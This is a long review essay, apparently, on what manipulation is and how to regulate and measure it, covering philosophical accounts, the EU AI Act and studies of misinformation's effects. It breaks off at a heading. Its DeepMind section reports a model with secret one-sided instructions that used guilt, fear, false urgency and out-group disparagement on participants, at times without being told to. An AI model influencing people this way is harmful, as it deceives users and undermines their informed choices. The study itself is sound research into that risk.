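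The usual alternative appeals to autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, write that manipulation "disrupts our capacity for self-authorship", because the manipulator decides for his target how and why she should act. Claudia Mills puts the complaint in terms of respect. She says a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so he will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. Massimo Renzo adds that the manipulator needs his target's reasoning and uses it for an end he has chosen, even when that end is her own happiness. The brother's lie fits this description well, because it works only if his sister draws a sensible conclusion from it.

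Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that people who value their independence would not want to remove all manipulation from their lives, since it is common in courtship. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy therefore has to show it by experiment.

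Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is not wrong as such and that a manipulator does wrong only when he infringes some other right. She could say that the brother wronged his sister only by lying. But suppose their mother really is worried, and he describes her tears again and again until his sister gives in. If he has still wronged his sister, Gibert has to name the right he infringed, and it has to be one that people already had reason to believe in.

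Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. More of them hold that there is normally a moral reason against manipulating someone, which a greater good can outweigh. Shlomo Cohen rejects this weaker view too. He counts the small manoeuvres that put a nervous guest at ease as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. His disagreement with the others is partly about which acts count as manipulation.

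### Four accounts and their hard cases

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. To manipulate someone is to intentionally influence her decisions by exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are usually obvious to the person being influenced. It also explains why targeted advertising worries people, since advertisers can learn a person's weaknesses from data she doesn't know they hold.

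Manipulators who hide nothing are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes, knowing this will make her feel very guilty. Janice can see exactly what he is doing, but she cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment, and that manipulation strictly succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. This reply does not fit Mike's case, because he conceals nothing and gets what he wants.

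Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, further objects that if influence stops being manipulation once the target notices it, then whether a car salesman has manipulated a buyer depends on how alert or lucky the buyer was. Klenk also worries that governments would then find it easier to train the public to notice tricks than to restrain the people who use them.

Noggle's account, first published in 1996, deals better with Mike's case. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Janice's guilt is out of proportion to a holiday, so Mike has manipulated her by the objective standard that other philosophers use, though somebody then has to say how much guilt is correct.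 Noggle first proposed using the manipulator's own standard. By that standard Mike hasn't manipulated his daughter, because he sincerely thinks that she ought to feel this guilty.

Nagging is harder for Noggle to classify as manipulation. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times a day does not make his parents believe anything false, and their irritation is reasonable. Noggle's more recent version therefore adds a second kind of mistake, acting against one's better judgement. This covers worn-down parents who know the phone is a bad idea but buy it anyway. Other parents may decide that a quiet house is worth the money, in which case they have made no mistake, though the teenager has behaved just as manipulatively.

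Klenk focuses on the manipulator's attitude rather than the target's state of mind. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to make a person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. He need not hide anything or lead her into a mistake. The account fits software that tries thousands of page designs and selects the one that keeps users longest, since the procedure never checks whether a design gives them a reason to stay.

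The account is broad enough to count parents who distract a toddler from a hot stove with a song as manipulators, as Klenk accepts. It seems it would also count a health agency that chose pictures for cigarette packets purely by how many smokers then quit. Klenk answers that "manipulation" should be a neutral term, and that whether a given case is wrong is a separate question. That is consistent, but anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself then needs a second theory of which careless influence is objectionable.

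The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudging, has reworded his definition of manipulation. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he called an action manipulative if it did too little to engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. That seems to cover dressing well for a job interview, since one good suit is poor evidence of what a person is like at work. In *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (American Academy of Sciences and Letters, 2026), an interview about his book *Manipulation* (2025), he defined manipulation as "a form of trickery" that fails to respect people as capable of reflective and deliberative choice.

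Requiring a trick helps to exclude the suit, but some of Sunstein's own examples fit that requirement poorly. In the interview he said that he would be desolate if people disliked his book, mentioned his two children and two dogs, and then said that this was manipulation. It was an open guilt trip, like Mike's. He also counts as manipulation a subscription that takes one click to start and a series of distant meetings to cancel, although the customer may understand exactly what the company is doing. Sunstein doubts that any exact definition will capture ordinary usage, but an approximate one may be enough for the legal right against manipulation that he wants.

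### Four tests for a machine

These accounts mostly describe people with aims and attitudes. But a recommender system, the program that picks the next video on a website, may steer its viewers even if no designer meant it to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) drew four possible tests for such a system from earlier work: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They found it hard either to require any one of these or to leave it out.

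A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. A recommender rewarded for viewing time, for example, gains if viewers become easier to hook. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path runs from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and one without any incentive could manipulate someone by chance. Examining the reward can also mislead researchers, because a language model may learn manipulative tactics by imitating the novels and web pages in its training text. Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives important because they expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn, and because designers can change them.

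In their sense, a system intends to influence someone if its behaviour makes sense as the product of planning towards an objective, so intent does not require a mind. To establish intent, a researcher would want to know what the system predicts its actions will lead to, and nobody can read that directly off a language model. Without the intent test, though, a recommender that tried a harmful tactic once while exploring at random would count as a manipulator, as would one that used it every day.

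Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking people is not a reliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself can prompt them to say they noticed something. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. A user might know that a recommender exists but not how it works, or know how it works but not what it has done to her tastes. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and does not agree has been coerced. Janice is a counterexample, because she knows what Mike is doing and resents it, but he has not coerced her, since she is still free to go to New York.

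Judging whether a system harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. For a recommender, the alternative could be random videos, a rival's recommender or no website at all, and each gives a different answer. If a viewer's politics would have drifted to the left without the system, somebody has to decide whether keeping her where she was harmed her. Yet if researchers leave harm out of the definition and count all intentional influence as manipulation, they condemn a program that arranges maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, because its purpose is to change what pupils believe about maths.

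None of the tests requires a false statement. Carroll and colleagues point out that telling someone about real, recent crashes may be enough to stop him boarding a plane.

### A prosecutor who tells no lies

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow devised a courtroom example in which nobody lies or reasons badly. A judge believes that 30% of defendants like the one before him are guilty. He convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50% and otherwise acquits, so without further evidence he would acquit everyone.

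A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible may choose which test to run. He has to commit to the test beforehand, tell the judge exactly how it works and report the result whatever it is. He picks a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent.

| Out of 100 defendants | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |
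| What the judge does | Convicts all 60 | Acquits all 40 |

Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so a flag raises the judge's estimate of guilt from 30% to exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor wins 60% of his cases although only 30% of the defendants are guilty. He could not do better with this judge, because if he flagged even one more innocent person in the hundred, the chance of guilt after a flag would fall below 50% and the judge would acquit everyone.

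This is not manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, because the judge knows what the prosecutor wants and how the test works. Nor is it manipulation on Noggle's account, since 50% is the correct estimate on the evidence, or on Sunstein's, since there is no trick and the judge deliberates as well as anyone could. Renzo comes closer to objecting, because the prosecutor has used the judge's own reasoning for the prosecutor's purposes, which is what Renzo thinks is wrong with manipulation. But Renzo also requires that the target respond badly to their reasons, and the judge responds perfectly.

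Klenk's answer is less clear. The prosecutor cares about giving the judge a reason to convict, because nothing else will move the judge, so in that sense he is not careless. But he cares about it only as a means, and would have used a flattering remark if that had worked equally well. Klenk describes a typical manipulator as someone who would have chosen his method even if it did not reveal the target's reasons. The prosecutor would not have chosen this test if it had not revealed the judge's reasons, because it would not have persuaded the judge. His general attitude to those reasons, however, is the one Klenk describes.

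By the criteria of Carroll and colleagues, the prosecutor has an incentive and an intent but is not covert. Whether there is harm depends on what we compare the test with. A judge who convicts at 50% regards freeing a guilty person and jailing an innocent one as equally bad. With no test he would free 30 guilty people, and with this test he jails 30 innocent ones, so by his own standard he is no worse off. Compared with a test that flagged only the guilty, this one leads him to make 30 avoidable mistakes. The innocent people in prison have a complaint on either comparison.

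Suppose the prosecutor instead lies about his test and says that it flags only one in seven innocent people. The judge expects 10 innocent people among every 40 flagged, so he thinks each has a 75% chance of being guilty. This time the judge holds a false belief and the real method is hidden from him, so this counts as manipulation on all four philosophical accounts. But he convicts the same 60 people as before. A researcher who looked only at the verdicts could not tell the honest prosecutor from the liar, so there is good reason to examine the process as well. Examining the process also has limits, because in the honest version a fair process with a well-informed judge still put 30 innocent people in prison.

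### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation by AI systems only when both the method and the result are bad. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. A companion clause, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

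If a chatbot had told the resident that her mother had collapsed, and she had left and escaped the flood, the method might well count as deceptive, but Article 5 would not apply because no significant harm was likely. Article 5 would not apply to the honest prosecutor either, because he has used no manipulative or deceptive technique, even though his test changes the verdicts and sends innocent people to prison.

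The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices in February 2025, though they do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a system is banned only if it meets all the conditions. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion that is open and respects people's freedom to choose. They also say the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, the case that concerned Carroll and colleagues.

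Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised an earlier draft of the Act for leaving its main terms undefined. Some of their complaints no longer apply. For instance, they objected that the draft clause on vulnerabilities protected "personality traits" without defining them, and the final version omits the phrase. Another complaint still applies. Article 5 is about distorted behaviour, but a system may first change what a person wants, and the harmful behaviour may follow much later. A recommender could spend two years giving a teenager a taste for gambling before he placed a bet, and by then it would be hard to prove that the system had caused the decision.

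The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. It lists "harmful manipulation" among the large-scale risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. It defines this as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, when the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition is wider than Article 5 because it includes beliefs, but narrower because it would not cover a case with a single ordinary victim.

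The Code also names persuasion as one of the means, whereas most philosophers define manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion. The Code might cover a model that moved millions of voters with accurate but one-sided arguments, depending on what counts as "distortion". Akbulut and colleagues read both the Act and the Code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

### What Google DeepMind measured

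Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure process and outcome separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in conversations about public policy, finance and health.

Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. The question might be about police use of live facial recognition, how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements sounded better. About a third then turned over cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions also required it to use specific manipulative tactics. The other did not mention such tactics, and prohibited it from deceiving people or making up facts.

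Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen investments. In the health experiments, they could ask for a health adviser and give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told everyone so at the end.

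To measure the process, the researchers had a second AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for them, and in 8.8% when they did not. The model therefore sometimes used these tactics merely because it had a side to argue.

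Those rates are approximate. The checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts and lay people also disagreed about the difficult cases, so part of the problem is that nobody has a precise rule for when a warning becomes an appeal to fear.

The outcomes differed much less than the tactics did. The percentages below are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started out neutral or already leaning the way the cards or the model pushed, and who moved at least half of the remaining distance. "Switched" covers people who began on the other side.

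| Outcome | Slanted cards | AI with a secret goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened choice | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
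| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The difference between the two versions of the model was statistically reliable in only three of the twelve rows: strengthened choices in finance and both changes of preference in health. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that more manipulative tactics do not necessarily make a model more effective. The tactics may still have made some difference, because the version told to manipulate did at least slightly better in every row. This is only weak evidence, since many of the gaps are tiny and the same people appear in several rows. Any real effect may come as much from the permission to deceive as from the eight tactics, because only the other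 version was told not to deceive.

The model did far better than the cards in finance but had little effect in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were presented as reviews by other users. Indian participants differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to commit to action, so measuring only beliefs would have given a misleading picture of their response.

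Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with changed minds. Participants changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory and were not corrected for the number of comparisons. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since fear may put people off, or the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

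For someone who defines manipulation by its process, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is the important result, because every manipulative reply treats a person badly even if she ignores it. For someone who defines it by outcome, the two versions are almost equally worrying, and deleting the manipulative instructions would achieve little. The study also weakens one practical argument for counting tactics, which is that developers can do it before they release a model and use the count in place of expensive experiments on people. That would work only if the count predicted effects, and in these experiments it predicted them poorly.

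The outcome figures, however, measure how many people moved towards the side the model was arguing for, not how many were harmed. Some of those people may have heard a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive" efficacy. They could not ethically cause anyone significant harm, so the results cannot show whether a system would meet the test in Article 5. The results also cover only one model, using text alone in a single sitting, with no attempt to exploit what the model might know about a particular person.

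Counting tactics may also miss the manipulation that Susser and colleagues care about most. In both versions the model had secret instructions to push one side, while participants in the finance and health experiments thought they were trying out a new advice service. If manipulation is wrong because the influence is hidden, a reply with no guilt, fear or false urgency could still be manipulative, because the reader did not know the model had been told to favour one side.

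## The case that the danger is exaggerated

The people in Google DeepMind's experiments had signed up to talk with a model, which then tried to change their minds. In ordinary life, a misleading message has to reach people first, and it competes with everything else they read and watch. Several social scientists argue that most people rarely see such messages, and that those who see many had usually made up their minds beforehand. *Nature* published both sides of the dispute in its 6 June 2024 issue. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argued that public debate overstates how much false content people see and how much it affects them. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) called the fight against misinformation "valid, warranted and urgently required".

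### How much false content people see

Much of Budak and colleagues' case concerns exposure figures reported without a total to compare them with. Before the 2016 US election, posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook. The press repeated that number widely but paid far less attention to a second estimate, that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

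Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Researchers who measured exposure found far lower shares, though most of their data are now at least five years old.

| Period and place | What researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, US | Visits to 490 untrustworthy sites | Visits to news sites | 5.9% |
| 2016, US | Links to untrustworthy sources | Political links seen on Twitter | 6.7% |
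| 2016–2018, US | Fake news sites | All media, including television | 0.1% |
| 2016–2019, US | Far-left and far-right channels | YouTube watch time | Under 0.5% |
| 2017–2021, US, UK, France and Germany | Visits to untrustworthy sites | Web traffic | 0.1–4.4% |
| October 2025, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain | False or misleading posts, weighted by views | Posts on five contested topics | 1% (LinkedIn) to 25% (TikTok) |

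The first five rows come from Budak and colleagues' review. Most of these studies classified whole sites or channels, not single articles. This overstates exposure by counting accurate stories on untrustworthy sites, and understates it by missing the false stories that reputable sites sometimes publish. The choice of denominator can matter more than either error. The French paper *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) cites an estimate that fake news takes up 0.16% of the time people spend online, but 5% of the time they spend on online news.

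The last row comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The fact-checking group and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts and sampled 500 for each platform in each country, weighting posts in proportion to their views. Professional fact-checkers read the sampled posts and found false or misleading claims in about 25% of those from TikTok, up from 20% in the spring of 2025. The share was 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. About a quarter of the misleading TikTok posts contained AI-generated material.

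These figures don't describe everything that people see, so they don't necessarily refute the sceptics. On most platforms the researchers found posts by searching for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, and the rest were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Nobody outside TikTok knows how much of what a user watches is on these topics, but if it were 5%, a 25% share of those posts would be 1.25% of her total, well within the older range.

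The choice of keywords also adds uncertainty that Science Feedback's margins of error leave out. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the spring 2025 data in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* and found that this uncertainty can be larger than the uncertainty from sampling the posts.

The right denominator for measuring false content depends on the question. Someone asking whether social media is mostly false should count all posts, including dance videos and football. For a parent looking for information about a vaccine on TikTok, the share of health posts that are false is more useful.

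### The small group that sees most of it

Averages also hide how unevenly people are exposed to this material. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In a study covering 2016 to 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content.

Budak and colleagues think most heavy users of fringe content go looking for it. In one American study, only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers reached those videos through subscriptions or links from fringe sites. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare". When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January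 2021, its users moved to similar sites, and consumption of fringe content did not measurably fall.

Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, draws a different conclusion from the same concentration. *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (Borel and Rothschild, 2024) brought him together with the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. Van der Linden argued that a campaign need not convince a whole population, because a few percentage points can decide an election and a vulnerable subgroup may supply them. He also thinks the averages may be far too low, because nobody can add up what one person sees on Instagram, WhatsApp and cable television and hears from her neighbours.

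Budak and colleagues accept much of this. They want researchers to measure the heaviest users because the risk of harm is greatest among them, and they expect exposure to be higher outside the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, countries other than the United States received only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content. The remaining disagreement is about whether the content caused heavy users' views and behaviour.

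### Whether falsehoods create beliefs or follow them

Mercier argues that people are hard to persuade. He says humans would not have gone on communicating if listening to others had harmed them on average, and even three-year-olds take account of whether a speaker is an expert and means well. These points don't fully support his conclusion, because people can benefit from listening on average and still be open to particular tricks, as the experiments on repetition show.

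His more direct evidence comes from studies of advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytising, which he says find very small effects. He sees no reason why misinformation would be different. Many people ignore even accurate hurricane warnings. On this view, the resident by the river is more likely to disregard the official than to believe the forger.

If false stories persuade so few people, their popularity needs another explanation. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, argue that polarisation and mistrust lead people both to consume misinformation and to behave in the ways that others blame on it. A man who distrusts his government may enjoy a story about microchips in vaccines and refuse the vaccine, but he would have refused it without the story. The philosopher Dan Williams takes the same view in *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease* and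 describes the alarm since 2016 as a "societal panic". Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier extended the argument to generative AI in 2023, reasoning that a larger supply of false content changes little if demand for it stays the same.

Those who think the danger is exaggerated also warn against treating correlation as cause. Political polarisation and social media use have grown together, but Budak and colleagues report that Americans randomly assigned to leave Facebook disliked the other party as much as before. Their views on issues did become less polarised. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups. In 2023, Zoë Adams and colleagues compared work from many disciplines and concluded that nobody had reliably shown that misinformation causes the misbehaviour attributed to it.

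Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that misinformation feeds social problems, which then make people readier to believe more of it. Van der Linden asked Mercier where the people who attacked the Capitol got the idea that someone had stolen the election, since people do not wake up one morning and storm a building. Mercier answered that people in a conflict come up with such beliefs by themselves, because they want good reasons for attacking the other side. In a separate interview, he said that broadcasters had suggested the election would be rigged because that was what their audience wanted to hear, and that this had only a marginal effect.

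Mercier and van der Linden also disagreed about a case with better records. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper, since retracted, that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. Mercier, relying on American research, said that vaccination rates did not drop at all when the media took up the story. Van der Linden replied that vaccination rates in Britain had fallen sharply. Undark's fact-checkers confirmed that British rates fell after the paper, and that Americans reported more vaccine injuries.

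The fall in British vaccine uptake is a problem for the view that misinformation only expresses distrust people already have. Altay and Mercier concede that misinformation shapes the form false beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But that form can affect what people do. If a parent who is vaguely uneasy about injections hears that a particular vaccine causes autism, they have a reason to refuse that vaccine.

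Experiments support a modest causal effect of false health claims on people's intentions. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association with van der Linden as lead author, reviewed studies in which people read such claims and then reported their intentions. Some studies found small declines in willingness to vaccinate, while others found no effect on some intentions, and the statement concludes that the average impact is small. Mercier could accept that conclusion. He thinks additional money or attention would be better spent on other problems, though he does not call work against misinformation useless. Van der Linden, by contrast, thinks misinformation aggravates other dangers such as war and climate change.

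### A word that experts define differently

In their debate, van der Linden and Mercier both accepted that outright fake news makes up between 1% and 5% of the news people consume. But van der Linden also counts misleading material that contains some truth, and with that included he put the share at perhaps 20% or 30% of what people see about health. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, likewise argue that misinformation is common enough to matter if the definition is "reasonably inclusive".

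Specialists disagree on how broadly to define misinformation. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* reports the views of 150 academics who study the subject, collected in December 2022 and January 2023. Of these, 43% chose "false and misleading information", the most popular definition. Another 40% chose definitions that apply only when someone spreads the material unintentionally, and 11% would count only false information. Most agreed that conspiracy theories and pseudoscience qualify and that satire does not. On other cases, their views differed by discipline.

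| Statement | Psychologists who agreed | Political scientists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda is misinformation | 72% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan headlines are misinformation | 64% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines are misinformation | 54% | 22% |
| Misinformation played a decisive role in the 2016 US election | 54% | 14% |

The survey's data did not confirm that the last row can be explained by the three above it, though people who count more things as misinformation might find it easier to believe that misinformation decided an election.

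Sceptics argue that defining misinformation broadly, to include misleading content, invites abuse. Plain falsehoods are uncommon and fairly easy to identify. Misleading content is common, but somebody has to decide what misleads, and people notice a selective story more readily when it favours the other side. They can then apply the word to whatever they oppose. Governments have exploited this. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that authorities have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists since 2016 under laws against misinformation. This is a good reason for caution about who applies the label, but it does not show that misleading stories are harmless, which has to be tested by experiment.

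### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published such an experiment in *Science* in May 2024. Watts also co-wrote the sceptical article by Budak and colleagues. Allen, Watts and Rand reasoned that content has a wide impact only if many people see it and it changes what those people do, so they measured persuasion and exposure separately and then combined the results.

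VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and answered again. A single false item lowered their intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not vary significantly with political party or earlier intentions, which counts against the idea that such claims affect only people who are already convinced.

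In the second experiment, 10,122 people saw items from a set of 90 widely shared vaccine articles. Other participants rated the headlines for surprise, plausibility, familiarity, political slant and how harmful they made the vaccine seem. Only the harm rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. Once the researchers controlled for that rating, whether the headline was false no longer made a significant difference.

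They then used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, weighting each link by its views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion for all the links. That is about one view for every 27 of Facebook's 233 million American users. Multiplying that rate by 1.5 points gives a drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the study's own estimate of 0.05.

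For unflagged stories that made the vaccine seem dangerous, the estimated drop was 2.28 points, 46 times the drop for flagged falsehoods. Each view of an unflagged story had less effect than a view of a flagged falsehood, but there were hundreds of millions more of them. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the most striking example, a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined with the news that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after being vaccinated and that federal health officials were investigating why. More than 50 million people saw it, about six times the views of all the flagged links together. The headline mentions one death but omits how many vaccinated people had come to no harm, a fault that Budak and colleagues also find in reporting about misinformation.

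Both sides can use these results. The flagged falsehoods, which are what most people mean by fake news, had almost no effect in total, as the sceptics would expect. But accurate but misleading stories in mainstream outlets had a large effect, which supports van der Linden's wider definition and is hard to reconcile with Mercier's view that mass persuasion barely works. This fits better with the position of Budak and colleagues, who do not deny that false or misleading claims cause harm, but argue that politicians and traditional news media often spread them to far larger audiences than social media accounts reach directly.

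The low exposure to flagged links supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because Facebook was deliberately showing those links to fewer people. The links might have spread further without that policy, so the low exposure does not show that moderation is unnecessary.

The estimate of 2.28 points is also uncertain. It may overstate any lasting effect, because the researchers asked about intentions straight after people read a headline, and Budak and colleagues point out that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly. But the data covered only links, so they missed videos, photographs and plain text posts. VaccineNation reports that about three million more Americans would have taken the vaccine if users had seen none of the flagged or sceptical content. A rise of 2.3 points among 233 million users would change the intentions of 5.4 million people, so the three million figure implies that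 a little over half of them would have acted on the change. Getting those extra vaccinations would also have meant hiding an accurate report of a death that officials were investigating.

### What might change their minds

Better access to platform data would narrow the dispute about exposure. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for random samples of 200,000 posts per language, and only LinkedIn supplied them. Van der Linden suspects that companies would publish their data if the content were wholesome. That inference is weak, because companies may also withhold data for fear of lawsuits or privacy breaches. Budak and colleagues suggest secure facilities like those in which approved researchers study confidential US census records. The most useful figure would be each person's total exposure across all platforms, with the heaviest users shown separately. If ordinary users turned out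 to see misleading claims every day, the sceptics would lose one of their main premises.

Exposure data alone would not show whether heavy users were already convinced, so researchers have to randomly vary what people see. Showing people dangerous falsehoods would be unethical, but a platform could reduce them for one group and leave another group's feed alone. In the closest existing experiment, researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the usual feed, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed after three months. This favours the sceptics, although three months is short and the users were not seeing only falsehoods.

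Such trials have to be large. By a standard rule of thumb, each of two equal groups needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the share who would act anyway and d is the difference the trial should detect. If half of people would vaccinate anyway, detecting a change of 2.28 percentage points takes about 7,700 people per group. Detecting a change of 0.05 points takes 16 million per group, which only a platform could provide. If a smaller trial found no effect from flagged falsehoods, the result would not be evidence for either side.

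A trial should measure what people do, and vaccination records would be a better test than questionnaires. Only 47% of the experts in the survey agreed that people sincerely believe the misinformation they endorse in questionnaires, so a change in answers may not be a change in belief. If people who saw fewer sceptical stories vaccinated more often, Altay and Mercier would have to give up the claim that such stories merely accompany refusals that would have happened anyway. If a trial large enough to detect a difference found none, van der Linden would have to look for the harm in indirect effects.

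Effects on society as a whole are harder to test than effects on individual users. Changing one user's feed doesn't change what her newspaper prints or what her neighbours repeat. A trial that changes individual feeds would therefore miss any harm that misinformation does by changing how journalists or politicians behave. Budak and colleagues think the total effect of social media on society is probably unknowable, as it is for television.

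## How far conversations with AI change opinions and actions

Researchers can test the effects of conversations with AI by choosing at random who has one, but they can't test the effect of social media on a country's history this way. In recent years they have run such experiments with more than 100,000 people, mostly in Britain and the United States. The results are directly relevant to Hugo Mercier's argument that people are hard to persuade, which he bases largely on the tiny effects of advertising and political campaigns.

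### How the experiments work

A participant reads a statement about a public issue, for instance that people seeking asylum should be free to work, and rates her agreement from 0 to 100. She then exchanges text messages with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and rates the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling, so that researchers can measure how much ratings change when nobody argues. If the average rating rises from 45 to 58 after the argument and from 45 to 46 after the neutral chat, the effect of the argument is 12 points.

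An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that a fifth of people moved by 60 and the rest not at all. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 still disagrees with the statement. Some studies instead report how many people changed sides, and those figures can't be compared with movement along the scale.

### How large the effects are

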